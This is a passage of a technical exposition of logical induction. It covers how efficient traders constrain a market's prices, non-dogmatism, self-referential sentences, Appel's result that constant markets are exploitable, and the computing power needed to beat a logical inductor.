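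The weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, determine how much each sentence counts. Their sum must be infinite, and an efficient rule must generate them, though the rule may depend continuously on market prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every such rule the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero.

If a rule selects only sentences priced near 80 cents and the proportion of true sentences among them converges, it converges to about 80 percent. A reasoner can easily fake this kind of calibration by pricing some certainties at 80 cents to offset other sentences that should be priced lower. The theorem also covers any efficient rule that picks out those certainties, and such a rule would reveal the bias.

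If the bias stayed below $-2\varepsilon$, a trader could profit by buying in long runs. In a run that starts on day $k$, it buys at most $\varepsilon/(1+k)$ of a share at a time and stops when its purchases add up to one share. The purchases are small because the average also covers the days before $k$, when the market may have underpriced sentences especially badly. Missing those days reduces the run's gain by at most about $\varepsilon$, so each run still gains at least $\varepsilon$ once its sentences are settled. The trader scales down new runs so that its total unsettled stake never exceeds a dollar.

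The bias need not converge, even if the market prices every sentence sensibly. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a particular very late digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who cannot compute these digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But each new cluster contains about nine-tenths of all the sentences so far, so at least 90 percent of them are true after a true cluster, and at most about 10 percent after a false one. The bias therefore keeps swinging to 40 points or more on either side of zero. An efficient trader cannot profit from this if it cannot predict the digits in time.

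Quick feedback makes a stronger result possible. If an efficient program can determine whether each counted sentence is true before the next one arrives, the bias converges to zero. The proof uses a trader that starts with a notional dollar and bets a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its current wealth each time, much as in Kelly betting. It never bets more than it has, so it cannot lose more than the dollar, and its gains compound. Whenever the bias is below $-3\varepsilon$, the logarithm of its wealth is at least $\varepsilon^2 \sum w_i$ minus a constant, so if this happens infinitely often, its wealth is unbounded.

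A sequence of sentences is **pseudorandom** with frequency $p$ if the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to $p$ under every weighting rule just described, so no efficient rule can find a pattern to use. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence on day $n$ then tends to $p$. Suppose $p$ is 10 percent but the price keeps falling to 7 cents. A trader buys whenever this happens, holding at most one unsettled share in total. Its purchases are themselves one of these weighting rules, so about 10 percent of them must pay out in the long run. Every hundred shares cost $7 and return about $10. Bad luck can outweigh this advantage only for a finite time, so the trader's losses are limited. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates the result with a bookie who keeps betting on later and later digits of π.

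### Unfounded certainty

All the traders described so far eventually become rich in every plausible world. A market can also err by becoming certain of something without proof, but no trader can exploit that error to become rich in every plausible world.

Let φ be a sentence that the theory cannot refute, and suppose its price tends to 0. A trader sets aside one dollar. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it owns ten shares and has spent less than a dollar. Its net worth is more than $9 in worlds where φ is true, and it has lost less than a dollar in worlds where φ is false. Because the theory never refutes φ, some plausible world always makes it true. The trader's highest plausible net worth therefore grows without limit, while its lowest never falls below −$1.

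A logical inductor must therefore give a limiting price above 0 to every sentence that the theory cannot refute. By the corresponding argument for selling, it must give a limiting price below 1 to every sentence that the theory cannot prove. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property **non-dogmatism**.

The trader's profit here is only hypothetical. If the theory can never settle φ, the shares will never pay out, and the trader has lost its dollar in every world where φ is false. This counts as exploitation only because the definition depends on the trader's outcome in the best plausible world as well as the worst.

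Suppose the definition of exploitation instead required unlimited profit in every plausible world. Take a sentence $b$ that the theory does not mention, and build a logical inductor for the theory with the extra axiom "not $b$". Its price for $b$ converges to 0, though the original theory gives no reason to think $b$ is false. A trader that made unlimited profit in every world consistent with the original theory, including those where $b$ is false, would exploit this logical inductor, which is impossible. Arbitrage can therefore force prices to agree with one another and with proofs, but it cannot rule out an unfounded belief that is consistent with everything proved.

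This makes non-dogmatism less like a Dutch book argument than the other results, since the reasoner need not face a sure loss. Its justification is closer to a general case for keeping an open mind. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can easily condition non-dogmatic beliefs on new sentences, whereas extreme beliefs can make this difficult. (A conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the new sentence, which fails if that probability is zero.)

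The minimum limiting price depends on how simple the hypothesis is. For some constant $C > 0$, every sentence that the theory cannot refute satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) \ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

where $\kappa(\phi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. For a 20-bit program, the minimum is $C/1{,}048{,}576$.

The proof uses a family of traders numbered by $k$. Trader $k$ buys up to $k+1$ shares of any sentence priced below $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}/(k+1)$. It spends at most $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ on each sentence, and these amounts add up to no more than a dollar. If no constant $C$ worked, then for every $k$, trader $k$ would at some point be worth at least $k$ dollars in a plausible world. A single trader could then hold a fraction $2^{-j}$ of trader $4^j$'s holdings for each $j = 1, 2, \dots$. It would risk at most a dollar in total, while its possible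 gains of about $2^j$ would grow without limit.

If a theory has infinitely many axioms, as standard set theory does, and they are consistent, a similar family of traders keeps their joint probability from tending to 0. This would happen if a market gave each axiom an independent 50 percent chance, since the first $n$ axioms together would have probability $2^{-n}$. The traders prevent it by buying these combinations when their prices fall too low.

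### Errors that go unpunished

A logical inductor can make any error on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that setting all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 still leaves a logical inductor. Non-dogmatism therefore applies only to limiting prices, and on any particular day the market may price an unproved conjecture at 1.

Some errors also continue forever because no efficient trader can detect them. Provability induction applies only when an efficient program can list the theorems. If recognising them among similar-looking falsehoods takes too long, each theorem's price still reaches a dollar eventually, but the $n$th theorem's price is not guaranteed to be close to a dollar by day $n$. In the clusters based on digits of π, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict. Each sentence is provable or refutable, so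 a trader with enough computing time to find the digits would gain about 50 cents per share.

It is less clear how much of a mathematician's judgement an efficient trader could reproduce. In a comment on Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, considered analogies between two areas of mathematics. If an efficient program can list two sequences of hard sentences whose truth values usually match, a logical inductor's prices for the two must become close, except where a difference between them gives better predictions. Mike Shulman replied that he was not sure many real analogies could be written as matching lists of sentences. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for guessing accurately, presumably a polynomial-time algorithm can use it to trade. If so, the market must eventually predict at least as well as they do, although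 the argument does not establish how long that would take.

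## Which restrictions on traders does the guarantee depend on?

Besides having limited computing time, a trader must place orders that vary continuously with prices and must keep its losses within a fixed limit in every plausible world. If either of these two restrictions were dropped, even sensible prices would fail the criterion. Winnings, by contrast, count even if they occur only in a world to which the market assigns almost no probability. As a result, the prices that a logical inductor eventually settles on would fail the criterion if a market posted them from the first day.

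### Continuous orders

Some sentences refer to their own prices. For each day $n$, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence $\chi_n$ that is true exactly when its price on that day is below 50 cents.

Suppose a trader buys one share of $\chi_n$ if it costs less than 50 cents on day $n$, and sells one share otherwise. If the price is 40 cents, $\chi_n$ is true, so the trader pays 40 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 60 cents, $\chi_n$ is false, and the trader keeps the 60 cents from the sale. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price.

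Like the trader in the proof of provability induction, this trader limits its losses by waiting for one sentence to be settled before it trades another. Each sentence is eventually settled, because computing the market's price on day $n$ is enough to determine whether $\chi_n$ is true. The trader's net loss never exceeds 50 cents in any plausible world, and its gains grow without bound, so it exploits every market. Neither MarketMaker nor any other method of setting prices can prevent this if traders may place discontinuous orders.

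MarketMaker can defeat a continuous version of this trader. Suppose the trader buys a share below 49 cents, sells a share above 51 cents, and changes its order linearly between those prices. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so it gains nothing. If this were the only trader, MarketMaker's tolerance on day 10 would keep the price within about two-thousandths of a cent of 50 cents.

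Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision. A trader can see the prices, but a small enough change in them barely changes its orders.

### Sentences about the market's own prices

The threshold need not be 50 cents. For any rational $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, let $\chi_n^p$ be true exactly when its price on day $n$ is below $p$. The **paradox resistance** theorem states that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach the threshold:

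$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n^p) = p.$$

To see why, suppose the threshold is 80 cents and the price is below 79 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence for each of those days is true, so a trader who buys then gains at least 21 cents per share. If the price is instead above 81 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days are false, and a trader who sells then gains at least 81 cents per share. Both traders can satisfy the continuity requirement by gradually reducing their orders to zero before the price reaches 80 cents.

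Even close to the threshold, each sentence is either true or false. A price of 79.99999 cents makes it true, and a price of 80.00001 cents makes it false. The theorem on bias implies that the proportion of true sentences must come arbitrarily close to 80 percent again and again. The price must therefore be just below 80 cents on most days and at or just above it on the others, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit. If traders could tell that the price was more than 80 percent likely to be below the threshold, they would buy and push the price up.

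Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at 10 tomorrow morning. If you become very confident that you will, your confidence is a reason to doubt the claim. If you become fairly confident that you won't, the claim starts to look true. Your belief ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side of it the scan will show.

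The same imprecision affects a market's beliefs about its prices for ordinary sentences. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences of the form "today's price of φ is above 70 cents". A logical inductor learns to price each listed sentence near a dollar when the price of φ is clearly above 70 cents, and near zero when it is clearly below. The theorem does not cover cases where the price of φ is within a small margin of 70 cents, though this margin can shrink towards zero over time.

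The continuity requirement also affects how far a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. Normally, if it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 50 percent, it should give the sentence at least 50 percent now. This fails for a sentence that is true exactly when its later probability is below 50 percent. Learning that the later probability will be 50 percent or more shows that the sentence is false, so its probability now should be close to zero. The theorem on self-trust avoids this problem by using a gradual condition instead of a sharp threshold. If a logical inductor supposes that the later probability will be exactly 50 percent, it gives the sentence a very low probability, but if it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50 percent, it gives the sentence roughly 50 percent.

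Such a sentence is paradoxical only for the market whose price it describes. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor, and the post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample. Let market A be any logical inductor, and let $\phi_n$ be true exactly when A's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents. Let market B be a logical inductor built to withstand a larger class of traders, who have enough time to compute A's prices. A's price for $\phi_n$ tends to 50 cents, while B's gets close to a dollar if the sentence is true and to zero if it is false. Their average is near 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. An efficient trader can exploit the averaged market by buying when the price is near 75 cents and selling when it is near 25 cents, gaining about 25 cents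 each time.

### Limited losses

A gambler with unlimited credit can profit from fair bets by doubling the stake after every loss. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences about distant digits of π, each true if a particular digit is even. The deductive process settles each sentence before the next one is due, but no efficient trader can predict the digits, so the market prices each sentence at 50 cents. A trader stakes $1 on the first sentence, which buys two shares that together pay $2 or nothing. After a loss it doubles the stake, and after a win it goes back to $1.

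| Bet in a losing run | Stake | Change since the run began, if this bet loses | Change since the run began, if this bet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | −$1 | $1 |
| 2 | $2 | −$3 | $1 |
| 3 | $4 | −$7 | $1 |
| 10 | $512 | −$1,023 | $1 |
| 20 | $524,288 | −$1,048,575 | $1 |

After each true sentence, the trader has $1 more than it had after the previous true one. If true sentences keep appearing, its winnings grow without limit, even though 50 cents is the right price. Changing the price would not prevent this. At any price $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, a trader who is $L$ dollars down can buy $(L+1)/(1-p)$ shares, which will recover its losses and gain it a dollar if the sentence is true. At 90 cents, for example, a trader who is $9 down would buy 100 shares for $90.

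The definition of exploitation excludes this strategy because the trader's net worth has no lower bound. If the digits behave like coin tosses, losing runs that cost more than all the winnings so far keep occurring, and the shortfalls grow without limit. By its millionth bet, for example, the trader has typically won about half a million dollars, but a run of 22 losses would cost $4,194,303.

With limited credit, the advantage disappears. A trader who can lose at most $1,023 has to stop after ten losses in a row. The trader has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing the first ten bets, and with them $1,023, and otherwise gains $1, so the expected gain is zero. In the market's construction, Budgeter imposes this kind of limit on every trader.

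Doubling can still exploit a market if losing runs have a maximum length. Suppose there are never more than five false sentences in a row, but the price stays at 50 cents. The trader's stake never exceeds $32, and it is never more than $63 down in any plausible world, even while the sentence after five false ones is unsettled. Its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. This seems right, because the prices don't reflect the simple pattern that a true sentence always follows five false ones.

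### Winnings in a single plausible world

In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proved that an efficient trader can exploit any market whose prices never change. The proof uses the fact that the definition counts winnings leniently.

This includes a market that always posts $\mathbb{P}_\infty$, the limiting prices of a logical inductor. These prices obey the laws of probability, give every theorem a price of one dollar, and avoid unfounded certainty. It is hard to see how a reasoner could improve on them by thinking more about the same theory, but a reasoner who held them from the start would not be a logical inductor.

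Appel's trader uses a tree of sentences about an infinite string of bits, and the theory proves nothing about the string. Level 1 of the tree has two sentences, "the string begins with 0" and "the string begins with 1". Level 2 has four, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and level $m$ has $2^m$. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, so the prices at each level must add up to a dollar. Otherwise, a trader could make a riskless profit every day. At least one sentence at level $m$ must therefore cost $2^{-m}$ dollars or less.

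Each day, the trader sells whatever it holds and spends one dollar on the next sentence in the tree. Since prices never change, the sale returns exactly what the trader spent the day before, so the trader never risks more than a dollar.

| Level | Sentences | Shares for $1 | Best-case net worth | Last day at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | $1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | $7 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | $1,023 | 2,046 |
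| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | $1,048,575 | 2,097,150 |

If the prices at a level are unequal, the cheapest sentence costs less than it would if they were equal, and the best case is higher. The trader's net worth never falls below −$1 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market.

The trader's highest values can all occur in the same world. If we follow the cheaper branch at every step of the tree, the price at least halves each time. In the world where the string follows that path, the trader is worth at least $2^m - 1$ dollars on the day it holds the path's sentence at level $m$. The next day, it sells those shares and buys a different sentence. In that world it is worth −$1 on most days, with brief and increasingly large peaks.

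A logical inductor can defeat this trader by changing its prices. Suppose the price of a sentence rises from 12.5 to 25 cents on the day the trader buys it and falls back the next day. The trader gets four shares for its dollar and sells them for 50 cents. Repeated losses like this eventually take the trader below any fixed limit.

Appel found such a tree in ordinary arithmetic using statements about consistency. The first bit records whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, the second whether it remains consistent with that statement added, and so on. A commenter on the post points out that some strings are impossible, because the second statement implies the first, and suggests using self-referential sentences that avoid this problem. Without this change, the trader would still exploit the market, but more slowly. Each statement implies all the earlier ones, so level $m$ has $m+1$ possible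 strings, and the cheapest costs at most $1/(m+1)$ dollars.

### Weaker definitions of exploitation

Appel divides the criterion into two requirements. A market must prevent arbitrage, which profits in every plausible world, and it must not price anything so low that a trader could become arbitrarily rich in just one of those worlds. The second requirement implies non-dogmatism and is the one the constant market fails. Appel suggests two ways to weaken it.

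One proposal is to count unlimited winnings only if they occur in a set of worlds that has positive probability under some suitable measure. Appel argues that no program can generate the path of cheapest branches, because if one could, a logical inductor's limiting prices along the path would stay above some fixed positive level. It may be unreasonable to require safety in a world that nobody could describe.

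By itself, this proposal doesn't exclude Appel's trader. At every level, each world makes exactly one sentence true, and the trader holds that sentence for a day. If the prices at each level are equal, the trader's peaks therefore grow without limit in every world, and these worlds together have probability 1. The limit of a logical inductor also gives positive total probability to worlds where the trader's peaks are unbounded. This follows because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable distribution, the limit gives each opening string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it, and fair coin tossing is one such distribution.

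The other proposal requires the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world. Appel's trader would fail this test because its net worth keeps falling back to −$1. But the same commenter sketches another trader that would pass. It buys longer and longer conjunctions, $\phi_1$, then "$\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$", and so on, spending $2^{-n}$ dollars on the $n$th. It chooses the sentences so that the $n$th conjunction costs at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so it gets at least one share each time. After ten purchases, it has spent less than a dollar and holds at least ten shares. In a world where all these sentences are true, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's net worth tends to infinity without falling back.

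The trader has to find sentences that are cheap enough. If prices were equal at each level of the tree, it could buy 0, 00, 000 and so on, but in a logical inductor's limit such a simple string keeps a probability above some positive number. The trader therefore works through a list of all sentences, testing candidates for each place in the series. If a conjunction is too expensive, the trader sells it and all the later ones, gets its money back because prices are constant, and tries another sentence. The commenter doesn't explain how to make these tests continuous but expects the details to be routine.

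Combining the two proposals does protect the constant market, if its prices are coherent and are used as the measure. A trader would then exploit the market only if its net worth tended to infinity in a set of worlds with positive probability. Suppose the trader can lose at most $1, and add that dollar to its net worth so that the total is never negative. Every trade is fair according to the market's probabilities, so the average total across all worlds stays at $1. If the total tended to infinity in worlds with a combined probability of 1 percent, then on some day it would exceed $400 in worlds with a combined probability of at least 0.5 percent. The average that day would be at least $2, which contradicts the fixed average of $1.

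But if the measure comes from the market, the new definition allows the unfounded certainty that non-dogmatism forbids. A market that priced an unsettled sentence at zero would give zero probability to the worlds where that sentence is true, so a trader's unlimited gains in those worlds would not count. To prevent this, the measure would have to come from outside the market and give positive probability to every sentence the theory cannot refute.

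Appel concludes that the criterion seems too strong, and that it restricts "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" instead of the limit itself. One could defend restricting how beliefs change, because a reasoner could satisfy a criterion on final prices alone while pricing every theorem at zero until it finds a proof.

That defence does not explain what is wrong with a reasoner who has the final prices from the start. Such a reasoner has no theorems left to learn, and Appel's trader gains nothing on average according to the market's own probabilities. The criterion does seem too strong in this case.

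The excess strictness matters less for reasoners that a computer could run. The result in *Embedded Agency* on computable probability distributions implies that a computable market with constant prices must contradict a sufficiently rich theory somewhere. A trader can exploit the contradiction by ordinary arbitrage and profit in every plausible world, so such a market would fail under the weaker definitions too. Appel's argument leaves open whether the stronger criterion also excludes any reasonable computable market whose prices change.

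## How much computing power does a trader need to beat a logical inductor?

By definition, no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor. A trader with enough time to compute the inductor's prices for the day can always exploit it. Between these limits, the computing power needed depends on the inductor, because some withstand much larger classes of traders than others.

### A trader that computes today's prices

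A short derivation from the definitions of Garrabrant and colleagues gives the upper limit for any consistent theory that can describe computation, such as Peano arithmetic. The derivation uses the self-referential sentences $\chi_n$, each true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. The continuity requirement stops a trader from switching abruptly between buying and selling at that price, but a trader with enough computing time can get the same result without switching.

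The market is computable, so some program produces its prices. On any day $n$ when the trader has no unsettled bet, it does the following:

1. It runs the market's program to find the price $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)$.
2. If the result is below 50 cents, it orders one share of $\chi_n$, whatever the price. Otherwise it sells one share, whatever the price.
3. It waits until the deductive process settles $\chi_n$, and then starts again.

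The order is a fixed number, so it is continuous in the prices. The trader calculates the price itself instead of reading the posted price, and the two must agree because the same program produces both.

The bets pay off just as they would for the discontinuous trader. Each gains at least 50 cents once settled, and can lose at most 50 cents in any plausible world until then. After $k$ settled bets the trader is worth at least $k/2$ dollars in every plausible world, so it exploits the market.

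MarketMaker can defeat any trader whose orders it can compute. It cannot compute this trader's orders because it would have to run the trader, which runs the market's program, which runs MarketMaker for the same day, and so on without end. TradingFirm avoids this regress by stopping each trader's program at a polynomial time limit.

We can use the same trader to prove that no logical inductor runs in polynomial time. If one did, the trader could find the price of $\chi_n$ in polynomial time. It could also spread the work of checking old bets over many days, like the trader in the proof of provability induction. The trader would then be efficiently computable and still exploit a logical inductor, which is impossible.

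We get a stronger result by having the trader run the market's program for at most $n^5$ steps on day $n$ and place no order if the program has not finished. This trader always runs in polynomial time. If the program finished within the limit on infinitely many days, the trader would win infinitely many bets. So the program must take more than $n^5$ steps to price $\chi_n$ on all but finitely many days, and the same is true for any other polynomial.

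A similar limit holds for programs that predict a sequence of bits. The post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* compares predictors by the probability that they get the first $n$ bits right. One predictor dominates another if its probability is always at least some fixed fraction of the other's. The post proves that a predictor running in $O(f(n))$ time cannot, in general, dominate every predictor with the same time limit. The counterexample is a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor's probability of getting the first $n$ bits right is then at most $2^{-n}$, while a second predictor that runs a copy of the first and always picks the bit with the lower probability is always right.

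*Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (2026) uses the same kind of self-defeating construction, diagonalization, against the trader. For any computable trading algorithm, it builds an environment that defeats that algorithm. In both cases, the side that can simulate the other wins. A logical inductor is safe from polynomial-time traders because it can simulate all of them and none of them can simulate it.

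There is a sequence of prices that no computable trader can exploit, but no program can compute it. The sequence exists because there are only countably many computable traders, and the fixed-point argument works for any countable list of traders.

### Larger classes on sparser days

Polynomial time is a less important boundary than it may seem. In the post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, Scott Garrabrant proves that anyone who has a logical inductor also has one that withstands exponential-time traders. They only need to read its prices less often. If $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ is a logical inductor over the deductive process $\overline{D}$, then the sequence

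$$\mathbb{P}_{2^{2^1}},\ \mathbb{P}_{2^{2^2}},\ \mathbb{P}_{2^{2^3}},\ \dots$$

is a logical inductor against exponential-time traders over the correspondingly sparse process $D_{2^{2^n}}$. Exponential time here means at most $c \cdot 2^{n^c}$ steps on day $n$, for some constant $c$.

| Day of the sparse market | Day of the original market |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
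| 5 | 4,294,967,296 |

To prove this, suppose that an exponential-time trader exploits the sparse market. A second trader can copy its orders in the original market on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and do nothing on other days. The copy runs in polynomial time because its limit depends on the original day number, which is much larger. For example, a trader limited to $2^{n^2}$ steps has $2^{100}$ steps on day 10 of the sparse market. That is day $2^{1024}$ of the original market, where even a limit equal to the day number allows $2^{1024}$ steps. Between trading days, the copy's holdings stay the same and new proofs can only remove plausible worlds, so its losses remain bounded. The copy would therefore exploit the original logical inductor, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

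The days have to be this far apart because on days numbered $2^n$, a polynomial limit would allow only about $2^{kn}$ steps for some fixed $k$, which is fewer than $2^{n^2}$ once $n$ is larger than $k$.

Choosing a time limit therefore partly means choosing how much work counts as a "day", which has no fixed length. The sparse market packs much more work into each day. By its fourth day, the standard deductive process has already listed every theorem with a proof of up to 65,536 characters.

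The converse fails. Take a market that withstands exponential-time traders and use its prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, but post a price of 0 for every sentence on all other days. The sparse sequence is still safe, but in the full sequence the price of "1+1=2" keeps jumping between 0 and nearly a dollar, which even a simple trader can exploit.

If no exponential-time trader can beat a market, no polynomial-time trader can either, so the market is a logical inductor in the ordinary sense. Exponential time is therefore not enough to beat every logical inductor. Beating a market like this one takes more than exponential time, but a trader with enough time to compute the market's prices can always do it.

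The class of traders can also be made smaller. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction would work just as well with linear-time traders, although the resulting market would lose some of the properties they prove. Their proofs give some idea of which properties take little computation to enforce. The traders that force limiting prices to obey the laws of probability need only about $\log n$ steps to write down the order for day $n$. The trader they use for non-dogmatism takes about $n^3 \log n$ steps, so a linear-time version of that theorem would need a faster trader.

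### Running time and speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. The price search alone makes it far too slow to be practical. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are $101^{20}$ possible price lists, or about $10^{40}$. MarketMaker has to check each list it tries against up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of truth values. The algorithm also has no way of directing its effort, so someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make it concentrate on related sentences.

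A faster algorithm might exist, but it could not run in polynomial time. *Logical Induction* predicts a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to approach their limits. The paper leaves the form of this trade-off open, but proves that no logical inductor can have a computable bound on that number of days.

Such a schedule would be a function $f(\phi, \varepsilon)$ that gives a deadline for every theorem φ and every margin of error $\varepsilon$. After day $f(\phi, \varepsilon)$, the price of φ would always be above $1 - \varepsilon$. If a program could compute $f$, another program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

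- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a missed deadline, meaning a whole number $b$ and a day $n > f(\phi, 1/b)$ on which the price of φ is $1 - 1/b$ or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and the second cannot because theorems never miss their deadlines. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below a dollar, so φ eventually misses a deadline and the second search succeeds. A program that computed $f$ would therefore let us decide whether any φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for a theory that can describe computation, so no program can compute $f$.

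The argument needs deadlines for every margin of error. If it had deadlines only for a margin of one cent, an unprovable sentence whose price settled at 99.5 cents might meet every deadline.

A different kind of guarantee covers whole families of sentences. Suppose that an efficient program lists $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, and that the price of each $\phi_n$ reaches at least 80 cents after day $n$. If the day-$n$ price of $\phi_n$ were below 75 cents for infinitely many $n$, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying a share at the low price and reselling it after the rise, holding one share at a time. The day-$n$ price must therefore be close to 80 cents or higher once $n$ is large. Garrabrant and colleagues call this **preemptive learning**. In general, let $h_n$ be the highest level (strictly, the supremum) of the price of $\phi_n$ from day $n$ onwards. Then $h_n$ and the day-$n$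 price of $\phi_n$ have the same lower limit as $n$ grows, where a sequence's lower limit is the lowest level that it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

The market's prices cannot keep lagging behind its later prices in a way that an efficient trader could exploit. But the theorem gives no bound on how large $n$ must be before this takes effect.

### Any finite stretch can be nonsense

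The theorem that allows a logical inductor to price everything at 0 on day 23 applies to price changes on any finite number of days. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor.

The proof is simple for markets that give only finitely many sentences a price above 0 each day, as the standard algorithm does. Suppose the changes end on day $N$ and some efficient trader exploits the altered market. A second trader can store the altered prices for the first $N$ days in its program and place the same orders as the first trader from day $N+1$ on. It misses only the trades of the first $N$ days, which are worth at most a fixed amount. It would therefore exploit the original logical inductor, which is impossible.

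A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a market is a logical inductor, because the same record could be the beginning of a logical inductor or of a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever after. The limit of $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars on a trader's winnings comes from the standard algorithm rather than the criterion, so it no longer applies if someone overwrites that algorithm's prices.

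Finite changes also explain why the result about $n^5$ steps has to allow exceptions. A program could store the first billion days of prices in a table and look them up quickly. But the table would have to end, and from then on the program would be slow.

### Letting traders ask about prices

An ordinary trader does not see the day's prices while it works out its rule. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a variant in which the trader can look up prices through an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions without using any computing time, and then place an ordinary order.

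An oracle that gave exact answers would make every market exploitable. A trader could look up the price of $\chi_n$ and bet on the winning side, as the trader that computes prices does, but with almost no computation. An oracle therefore has to blur its answers in some way.

Random sampling is one way to do this, and the paper proposes it as another variant. If the price is 60 cents, the trader receives the answer "true" with probability 60 percent and "false" otherwise, instead of seeing the price itself. A price just below 50 cents gives almost the same mixture of answers as a price just above it, so the trader's average order changes gradually with the price. Because the trader's orders are now partly random, the criterion would require only that, with probability 1, no trader exploits the market.

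A reflective oracle, by contrast, answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, even if that program consults the oracle itself. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. If the price of $\chi_n$ is exactly 50 cents, a trader who asks whether it is above 50 cents can get a random answer. The trader then buys half the time and sells half the time. Since $\chi_n$ is false at that price, the trader loses 50 cents when it buys and gains 50 cents when it sells, for an average of zero.

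A market and its traders can query a reflective oracle about each other's output without an endless regress. This does not get around the earlier limit on computable markets, because the oracle does the hardest part of the computation. If an ordinary program computed the oracle's answers, a trader with time to run that program could compute the prices exactly and exploit the market again.

### Is the criterion too strong for a bounded reasoner?

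One objection to the criterion concerns the binary digits of π, which have no known pattern. A sensible reasoner who has not computed the $n$th digit should presumably assign 50 percent probability to the claim that it is 1. Yet provability induction requires a logical inductor's price for this claim on day $n$ to be close to the correct value, 0 or 1, once $n$ is large. This looks absurd because it seems to require learning a pattern that isn't there.

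But the trader who enforces this requirement doesn't need a pattern, because it has time to calculate the digit. John Machin's formula of 1706,

$$\pi = 16 \arctan\tfrac{1}{5} - 4 \arctan\tfrac{1}{239},$$

turns π into two series. Even the slower one gives more than four new binary digits per term, so a little over 200 of its terms are enough for the first thousand digits. Finding the $n$th digit this way takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. (A long run of identical digits could call for extra precision, but proved limits on how closely fractions can approximate π keep the extra work polynomial.) If the market still charged 50 cents on day $n$, the trader could compute the digit and gain 50 cents by betting on it.

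The requirement is even stronger than the objection implies. A trader can also compute digit $n^2$ or digit $10n^3+3$ in polynomial time, so the market's prices for those digits on day $n$ must become accurate too. This is still reasonable, because the market's program already runs longer than any given polynomial in $n$ on nearly every day and so has time to calculate them.

The result is different for digit $2^n$, which on day 100 is digit $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The claim that this digit is 1 is short enough to write down quickly, but no known method can find the digit in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. Provability induction applies only if such a method exists. If there is also no efficient rule that can tell these digits from coin tosses, then by the theorem on pseudorandom sequences the price tends to 50 cents, as the objection holds a sensible reasoner's should. Garrabrant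 and colleagues make the same distinction using even more distant digits, at positions given by the very fast-growing Ackermann function.

The criterion is still demanding in other ways. A limit of $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial, but on day 10 it allows $10^{100}$ steps, far more than any physical computer could perform. The algorithm also cannot permanently ignore traders that come late in its list, because even a trader with a tiny weight can make unlimited profits if the market never responds to it. Logical inductors are therefore hard to approximate, since leaving out low-weight traders to save time can make the market exploitable.

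A much weaker standard would be too easy to meet. In the comments on Scott Aaronson's blog post *Stuff That’s Happened* (2016), the physicist Matt Leifer argued that logical omniscience is a pseudo-problem. He read the Dutch book argument as requiring only that people refuse bets they themselves believe are sure to lose. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is close to Hacking's proposal, which Eells had criticised as extremely weak. That standard penalises people only for contradicting what they already know, so they have no incentive to find out more. Requiring that beliefs not be "repeatedly exploitable by efficiently computable bookies" gives them that incentive, and a computable reasoner can still meet the requirement.

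We might be able to relax the criterion by considering only simple traders, which could mean those with short programs, and listing the simplest first. This ordering is easy to adopt and would give simple traders the lowest limits on their winnings.
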